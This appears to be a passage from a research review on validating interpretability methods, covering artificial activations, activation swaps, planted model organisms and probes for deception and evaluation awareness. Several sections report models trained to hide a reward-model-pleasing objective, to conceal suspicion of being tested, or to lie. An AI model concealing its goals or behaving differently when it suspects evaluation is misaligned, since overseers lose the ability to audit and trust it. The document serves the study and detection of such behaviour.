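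Even on these data, a probe would be an imperfect reference, because the other active features add noise along every direction. By a rough calculation, the best linear probe for one of the equally common features would have an AUROC of about 0.94. Comparing the decoder directions with the true ones avoids this problem.

### Swapping part of an activation

Other tests use the output of a real language model. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, illustrate this with a test of whether a model carries the one when it adds:

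1. The model computes 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 is 12, it should carry a 1, and the answer is 42.
2. The model computes 30 + 47. Since 0 + 7 is 7, there is nothing to carry.
3. The researchers run 17 + 25 again, but replace the part of the activation that they think represents the carry with its value from 30 + 47.
4. If they are right, the model should answer 32. The last digit is still 2, but the tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

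If the researchers think that a single direction d, of length 1, represents the carry, they change the activation to

h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base) d

where h_base comes from 17 + 25 and h_source from 30 + 47. The expected answer follows from the rules of addition and doesn't depend on a classifier. A probe's weights can supply d, so the test can grade a probe like any other method.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can separate the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity in Llama 2 7B. Suppose a method identifies a feature as the one for a city's continent. Copying that feature from a sentence about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the model's answer about the continent from Europe to Asia, but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The cause score is the share of these swaps that change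 the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Directions trained on swaps (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
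| Directions also trained to leave other attributes alone (MDAS) | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the target but would leave everything else intact. Neither the SAE latents nor the probe's directions improved on that, so the probe would have been a poor reference for judging the SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did better by learning its directions from the outcomes of swaps.

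The SAE had two handicaps. Swapping latents replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Huang and colleagues also chose the latents with a linear classifier, so a probe still influenced the SAE's score.

Mueller and colleagues removed that influence by choosing latents according to how well swapping them worked. They chose individual entries of the raw activation in the same way. The table shows how often swaps in Llama 3.1 8B produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

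| What the researchers swapped | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained on swaps (DAS) | 54% (65%) | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) |
| Selected entries of the activation | 47% (58%) | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) |
| Selected SAE latents | 38% (55%) | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) |
| The whole activation | 35% (45%) | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) |

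DAS has an advantage here because it is trained on the same kind of swap that the test measures. The raw entries are a fairer comparison for the SAE because both were selected by the same method, and the SAE latents did worse in all three columns. This agrees with the probing results but is independent evidence, because no probe was used to choose the latents or set the right answers.

A swap test needs a correct hypothesis about what the model computes. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores for the carry in addition were at chance. The model may add without carrying, or it may represent the carry in a non-linear form. A bad method would also produce a low score, so the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

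If non-linear methods are allowed, very flexible ones may find variables that the model doesn't have, just as a flexible probe can memorize its labels. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports on two extensions of DAS that used non-linear functions during training. Both raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. On the carry, the only extension with a reported result scored 53%, about the same as DAS.

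*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can map any network to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Swap tests therefore need some limit on the map, and most researchers choose linearity. These tests use the model's behaviour in place of the probe's labels, but they usually keep the assumption that a concept corresponds to one or a few directions.

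### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

A linear swap can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first and third always equal the input, the second is always 0, and the output is the third entry plus twice the second. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and output 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and output 5.

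Now a researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. This turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as if the direction carried the input to the output. But the first entry has no effect on the output, and the second never varies without the swap. The swap changed the output by using variation in the first entry to activate the second.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and repeating the swap. In the example, that leaves only the second entry, which is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1, which exposes the illusion. Researchers can also copy the complete state at the same place. Copying both of the first two entries gives (5, 0, 1), and the output again stays at 1.

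*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) takes published results on the sentences about Mary and John and compares swapping along a single direction with copying the complete state. Swapping along one illusory direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the complete output of the same component raised it by 8%. However, a direction that the original researchers had validated also had a larger effect than copying the complete state. A larger effect is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove an illusion. The concern applies particularly to DAS, which searches for directions that make swaps succeed.

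### How well random dictionaries score

Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether common SAE tests, including RAVEL, can distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on real activations but froze some of the weights at random values. In one version the decoder directions were random, and in another the encoder directions were. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

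| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline came close to the fully trained SAEs on all three measures, so the paper's conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. Across the designs, layers and models with repeated runs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. But the gaps on one-latent accuracy are small, and anyone who saw a score of 0.69 without a baseline might take it as evidence of a meaningful dictionary.

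The random decoder's accuracy with one latent is unsurprising, because that test uses only the encoder, which was free to learn. The random decoder's RAVEL score of 0.55 is close to the 0.5 for doing nothing, so learned decoder directions do matter for swaps, but they don't have to move far from their random start. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction a learned component of length 0.6. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves a component of only 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68.

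Random baselines can also show that a test isn't working at all. At layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the random versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a researcher who tested only at that layer would learn almost nothing about the SAE.

The experiment also raises doubts about the artificial data. On that data, TopK had recovered far more true features than the other designs, but on real activations its partly random versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplified setting.

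### Facts that experimenters plant by training

Experimenters can also train a known fact or objective into a real language model and see whether a method finds it. This test doesn't require the fact or objective to correspond to a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to evaluate natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Their test model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to pursue whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the models that grade answers during training.

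The model had learned about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford paper. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model using various tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice that it tended to add chocolate.

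Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate for agents that could search all the training data, where they tended to look in the wrong place, the later stages of training. It gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining documents, because they quickly found the fictional paper without it. SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

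Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the synthetic documents. But the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the planted knowledge, and its descriptions might have come from those weights instead of the activations. Results from a later layer are some evidence against this. An NLA there named individual biases but didn't mention reward models, so the descriptions depended on which activations the verbalizer received. A more direct control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from a model that was not trained on the documents.

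The grading may also have helped the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals as well as from its training data. The change is sensible for this task, but it benefits tools that read internals.

A larger uncertainty is whether a method that succeeds on one such test model will succeed on another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven techniques to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points. Differences in how easily a method found the same quirk should then come mostly from how the models had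 acquired it.

Activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, a process called distillation. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but the oracles succeeded on them only 16.3% of the time. Models that learned the quirk during ordinary preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, were also among the hardest to interpret. The ranking of the other training techniques depended on the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method.

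Researchers often mix unrelated text into the training data to make a planted quirk harder to find, but even this was unreliable. In eight comparisons using oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake quirk, so the differences between techniques probably weren't just noise.

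One possible explanation is that artificial training texts leave a stylistic trace in the activations, which a distilled model doesn't inherit. A probe could detect this trace too, as in the Taboo study, although Szablewski and colleagues did not test probes. Their models had about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Still, the results are a strong reason to treat the audit of Haiku 3.5 as a test on one example. A planted fact gives a known answer, but the test relies on the assumption that methods that can find it can also find objectives that arise on their own.

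### Changing a state that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot observe some states in a model or be confident that they have planted them, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, used the NLA to describe the activations, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. To check whether this measure tracks the model's suspicion, they changed the conditions in three ways that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion.

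The first experiment compared transcripts from safety and capability evaluations with transcripts from real use. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

One description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts, which is the threshold. The figure of 2 in 50 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Evaluations are therefore convincing only if they are far above the threshold. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly voiced suspicion, probably because 50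 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

In the second experiment, the researchers steered the model at every layer, using the difference in activations between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they sampled, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it. This happened even on evaluations where the model said nothing about being tested.

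This experiment still relies on the linear assumption, because it treats awareness as something that a fixed vector can increase or decrease. The result is also easier to obtain than it seems, because NLAs can often name the concept behind a vector built from labelled texts. The verbalizer may therefore have only described the vector that the researchers added. That would show that it can detect the vector, but not that the suspicion was present in the unsteered model.

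For the third experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The NLA measure was equal or lower on the rewritten prompts for all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

All three experiments test the direction of change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a measure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The approach assumes that researchers know which way each manipulation moves the model's suspicion, and that nothing else about the manipulation changes the descriptions.

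### Which tests fail for different reasons

The tests can support one another only if the same mistake wouldn't mislead them both. That depends on what each one knows or holds fixed, and what it has to assume:

| Test | Known or held fixed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Every true feature | Real features are sparse sums of directions |
| Interchange intervention | The input and the rest of the activation | The model uses the proposed variable, and a simple map can isolate it |
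| Planted fact | The fact and how often the model acts on it | Planted facts resemble natural ones |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | The prompt | The measure responds to the model's suspicion, not to the added vector itself |
| Rewriting evaluation prompts | The underlying task | The measure responds to the model's suspicion, not to the wording |

Artificial activations and linear swaps are poor tests of non-linear features, even together, since neither would reveal that a concept lies on a circle. They work better together on other errors, because each can catch some that the other misses. A dictionary that only fits the simplified statistics of the artificial data should fail to control a real model, and a swap that works through a pathway the model does not normally use should not help an SAE recover the features that experimenters chose for the artificial data.

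Planted facts complement both, because researchers don't have to specify what form the information takes. Their weakness is that results can depend on the training recipe, a problem artificial activations don't have. Two planted-fact tests that use the same recipe are much closer to a repeated measurement than to two independent tests. Testing a method on an ordinary fine-tuned model and on a distilled one with the same quirk would be more informative, because a stylistic trace could explain success on the first but is less likely to explain success on both.

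Comparing evaluations with real use and rewriting the prompts both change the text, so an NLA that reconstructed the text from the activations could pick up exam-like wording without detecting any suspicion. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so different wording can't explain its result. The added vector might, but rewriting doesn't add one. The NLA measure moved in the predicted direction in both the steering and rewriting experiments, which is better evidence than either gives alone, although both relied on the same NLA and the same grader.

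## Whether probes are a base layer for interpretability

Known answers of the kind that experimenters plant or compute exist for few concepts, so researchers will often fall back on a probe to check a newer method. That is sound if probes are a base layer, meaning a method that other methods can be checked against and that does not need those methods to check it in turn. The idea combines four claims:

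- **Assumptions:** a probe depends on fewer assumptions than the methods that researchers check against it.
- **Independence:** researchers can find a probe's errors without using those methods.
- **Coverage:** probes exist for the things those methods detect or describe.
- **Reliability:** when a probe and a newer method disagree, the probe is usually right.

A probe can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a nearly perfect sentiment probe does not help check a decoder's description of what a model is planning.

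### Assumptions and the case for probes

A linear probe is a very small instrument. For Gemma-2-2B it consists of 2,304 weights and a bias, while an SAE with 16,000 latents for the same model has over 70 million weights and a decoder has billions. The small size makes it less likely that the probe works out the answer by itself. Suppose a model reads two whole numbers, and its activation has one entry that is 1 if the first number is odd and another that is 1 if the second is odd. A probe for whether their sum is odd would have to give high scores to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and low scores to (0, 0) and (1, 1). But for any weighted sum s,

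s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

so no probe can do it. If a linear probe does detect odd sums on new examples, the model has probably combined the two facts already. A decoder could combine them itself. The protection is only partial, because a probe can detect that both numbers are odd by adding the two entries and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5, even if the model never made that connection.

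Probes also take little compute, and anyone with labelled examples can measure their error rate on new texts, whereas a decoder's sentence comes with no error rate. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well their dense probe detected harmful intent, which had seemed a complex task, and they expect probes to be useful for low-compute monitoring of the most capable models.

Probes make fewer assumptions overall than newer methods, but they need labels and a linearly decodable concept, while some newer methods do not. A newer method can therefore be right when labels are unavailable or the concept is not linearly decodable.

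### Finding a probe's errors

An SAE helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in the data for the probe that beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent. While preparing the data, they looked for SAE latents that responded differently to the harmful prompts from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that the harmful ones were all instructions, while Alpaca also contained questions. A probe trained on these data could have learned that questions are harmless, and would then have underrated a harmful request phrased as a question. A validation set from the same sources would not have revealed the problem.

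The team found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before training the probe that scored 0.999 out of distribution. They presume the probe would otherwise have learned these cues and generalized less well, but the size of the effect is unknown. They doubt they would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts by hand. They also think simpler methods could have found such flaws with more time.

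Kantamneni and colleagues support this second view. On a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one SAE latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It told the two apart because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were also punctuation, so the probe could have exposed the flaw in the dataset without the SAE. They first noticed the noisy grammar labels in CoLA because a latent for ungrammatical text was active on sentences labelled as correct, but later found that logistic regression picked out the same kind of mistake.

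An SAE may still have an advantage when a dataset has several flaws. A dense probe mixes every useful cue into one direction, and its highest-scoring examples may show only the strongest cue. SAE latents can show several cues separately. Many latents also come with ready-made descriptions, which makes the search for flaws quicker.

Researchers can also find errors using only well-designed test data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight lie-detection probes from earlier work. Three models answered yes/no questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers. A false answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant.

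In the simplest test, the true answers followed the assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. A harder version placed both answers after the character prompt. Another test set truth against obedience. The model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct but disobedient "(13)" above the wrong but obedient "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

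| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
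| Similar statements, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means that probe nearly always scored the obedient falsehood above the truth. The study tested whether probes were confounded by an answer's obedience, its likelihood, or its match with a character's private belief, and every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests.

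The last row shows results for a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they chose training data that break the link between truth and obedience. Its score on the character prompts is better evidence, since its training data included no characters.

Probes can be checked without newer methods, but only for flaws that someone suspects. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confound tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Some other confound must be responsible, and the tests don't identify it. An SAE might help find candidates, as it did with the question marks.

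### Concepts without a probe

Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of and labelled, whereas SAEs and decoders can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Researchers can then label those concepts and train probes on them. This is a useful check, but it depends on the newer method to find the concepts first.

Some concepts are hard to label even after someone has thought of them. Marks gives the example of a model that tells people what they believe is correct rather than what it believes is correct. If the two always match in the available data, a probe can't learn to distinguish them. Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems. He expects most of the value to come from overseeing a model's thinking when no data isolate the part of it that matters.

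Marks's main example is the method behind SAEBench's spurious correlation score, in which a person deletes the latents for gender from a classifier of professions. Unlike a gender probe, the method doesn't need examples that separate gender from profession. The demonstration became less impressive when simply deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks accepts that the task is easier than he had thought, but maintains that the method could solve problems that almost no other technique could.

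Another participant in the exchange doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since researchers willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put as much into creating the missing data. The lie-detection study supports that reply in one case, where a system prompt instructing the model to give wrong answers was enough to separate truth from obedience. It is harder to see what prompt would separate what a model believes from what it thinks the user believes on questions where nobody knows the answer.

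### When the model's concept differs from the label

Labels can also describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. The commenter who raised the "schmarmful intent" objection to the DeepMind study imagined that the model's concept had a correlation of 0.98 with the labelled one. If each concept applies to half the prompts, the two differ on 1% of them. A perfect yes/no detector of the model's concept would then have an AUROC of 0.99 against the labels. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the perfect detector would appear to misrank ten times as many pairs as the probe.

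The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a subtly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps him predict how they will fight, but it is less useful if he wants them to fight with honour as he understands it. The right standard similarly depends on the purpose. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs its own definition of harm, so a probe trained on that definition is a suitable standard. But a researcher who wants to predict when the model will refuse needs the model's concept of harm, and using the same probe as the standard would penalize a method for finding that concept.

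However, a mismatch this small would lower AUROC by only about 0.01 on familiar data, so it can't explain why a single latent failed to fit even the training set.

### Whether a classifier counts as interpretability

Calling probes a "base layer for interpretability" also implies that they belong to interpretability, which Marks argues they usually don't. If researchers use a probe only to classify examples and ignore the direction it has found, he counts it as a baseline from outside the field, like a text search.

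Whether probes count as interpretability affects what it means for an SAE to lose to one. If an SAE loses to another interpretability method, that method mostly gets the credit. But if it loses to an obvious baseline from outside the field, Marks concludes that the task needed less interpretability than people had thought, which should lower expectations of the whole field. He bases this on an auditing exercise in which searching the training data by meaning was a good way to find a model's hidden objective. But when people use a probe's highest-scoring examples to find flaws in a dataset, they learn something from the probe beyond its classifications, and Marks considers that arguably interpretability.

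By this reasoning, the same weight vector can be a baseline or a foundation, depending on its use. Using the harmful-intent probe as a baseline requires no assumption about how Gemma represents harm, so only its accuracy matters. But the absorption score uses a probe's direction as the model's own representation of a letter, and accuracy on labelled words is not enough to show that the model represents the letter that way. The evidence that probes are strong baselines therefore doesn't by itself justify using them as a foundation.

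### Probes for unspoken suspicion

A reference is most valuable where nobody can look up the answer, as when a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found a way to score probes on this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the sign in its answers but mention neither the sign nor its suspicions in its written reasoning. The sign then served as a label for each response.

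The researchers built every detection method on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant, and applied it to activations from before the sign appeared. Four of the ten probes were contrastive directions, computed as the mean difference between prompts that describe the situation as a test and prompts that describe it as real use. The other six came from the original model's reasoning, labelled by whether it voiced awareness of a test. The table compares one contrastive direction with the best version of each method, all at the point just before the model starts to reason:

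| Benchmark | Contrastive direction | Best probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The four contrastive directions did not transfer. Their medians ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and all four were below chance on WildChat. The best probe's median of 0.661 is the midpoint between its scores of 0.527 and 0.794, so it did not score near 0.661 on any benchmark. The BBH results mean little for any method, because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians drop to 0.53 for the best probe, 0.66 for the J-lens and 0.56 for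 the oracle. These medians are still inflated by selection, since they are for the best of ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts.

No method here is reliable enough to be a standard for the others, and the probes are not clearly the best. A researcher who used the contrastive direction as the reference on WildChat would have marked the J-lens wrong in many cases where it was right.

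Although that direction could not detect the behaviour, it did influence it. When Donnelly and colleagues used it to steer the model, steering one way raised the share of WildChat answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%.

The study has two limitations as a test of probes. First, the sign mainly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, although the original model's outputs had expressed suspicion about the user's intent on 14% of those requests. A probe that correctly detected this suspicion would therefore score badly. Second, the probes had to transfer from the original model to the fine-tuned one. A probe trained on the sign might do much better, but researchers would have that label only for a model they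 had trained to produce the sign.

### Missing labels for deception

Researchers often can't tell whether a deception probe is reliable, because they lack examples they can label with confidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Whether an answer qualifies depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from the text alone.

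A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, without representing what Alice believes. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes.

It may also be role play. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured him that the documents were safe, but it also narrated the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story.

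Or the prompt may have changed the model's beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. An answer that contradicts what Gemini normally says about itself might therefore be sincere.

The usual workarounds for these problems also have limitations. If researchers take labels from a model's written reasoning, they label as honest any deception the reasoning doesn't mention, and then can't distinguish a deception probe from a probe for written plans to deceive. If they train a model to hold a secret belief and lie about it, they still have to establish that it holds the belief. They could choose a broader target, any statement the model believes to be false, which provides more examples but also requires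 knowing the model's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues defined a flat-earther character's claims as lies, which makes the labels easy to check, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider it unclear whether this kind of role play involves any attempt to deceive.

Using the instruction as the label avoids questions about belief, but a probe could then score well without detecting lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which inserted responses made no claim about the fact in question, so none was more of a lie than another. Probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions still separated the two conditions.

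The forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes postpone the work of understanding a model rather than avoid it. Researchers can train a deception probe without knowing how the model works, but validating it may require access to the model's internal state or very extensive tests of its behaviour. If it requires access to the internal state, the probe would depend on labels that only a deeper method could supply, so that method would be the base layer for the probe.

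Even perfect labels might not be enough, because a probe needs deceptive answers to leave some consistent trace in the activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda mention a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece uncovers an attack by another. An opponent can notice the pattern, but each move may come from a general search, with nothing inside the program that represents "discovered attack". They don't think language models work this way, but the example shows that a regular behaviour needn't have a common internal cause.

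### How thermometers became reliable

Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes with thermometers is apt in a way they did not discuss, because thermometers also began without a secure standard. To check that a liquid expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter must already be able to measure temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, reports that thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26.

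In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass read 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees. Regnault's air thermometers relied on a mercury thermometer for a small correction, but at moderate temperatures the mercury thermometer's error was too small to matter.

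Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect and use it to build a better one, which then exposes the faults of the first. He compares it to seeing the scratches on his glasses by looking through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* adds that this circularity is harmless if an instrument that works on a different principle can break it. For instance, a gas thermometer can check a mercury one without assuming that mercury expands with heat. The SAE latent provided a similar check when it exposed a flaw in a probe's training data, even though the probe went on to outperform the SAE.

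Deception probes would fail Regnault's test of agreement. When both answers followed the character prompt, the earlier lie detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.90 on the same data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. A single general-purpose probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. They recommend separate probes for specific threats. Probes that passed the test could still be wrong, because they can agree by sharing the same errors.

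Thermometry also had the advantage of fixed points. Regnault's instruments gave different readings at 350 degrees, but everyone could calibrate them in freezing and boiling water. Labels for spelling, or for plainly harmful requests, can serve as fixed points for a probe. Researchers have yet to find an example of strategic deception that they can label with the same confidence.
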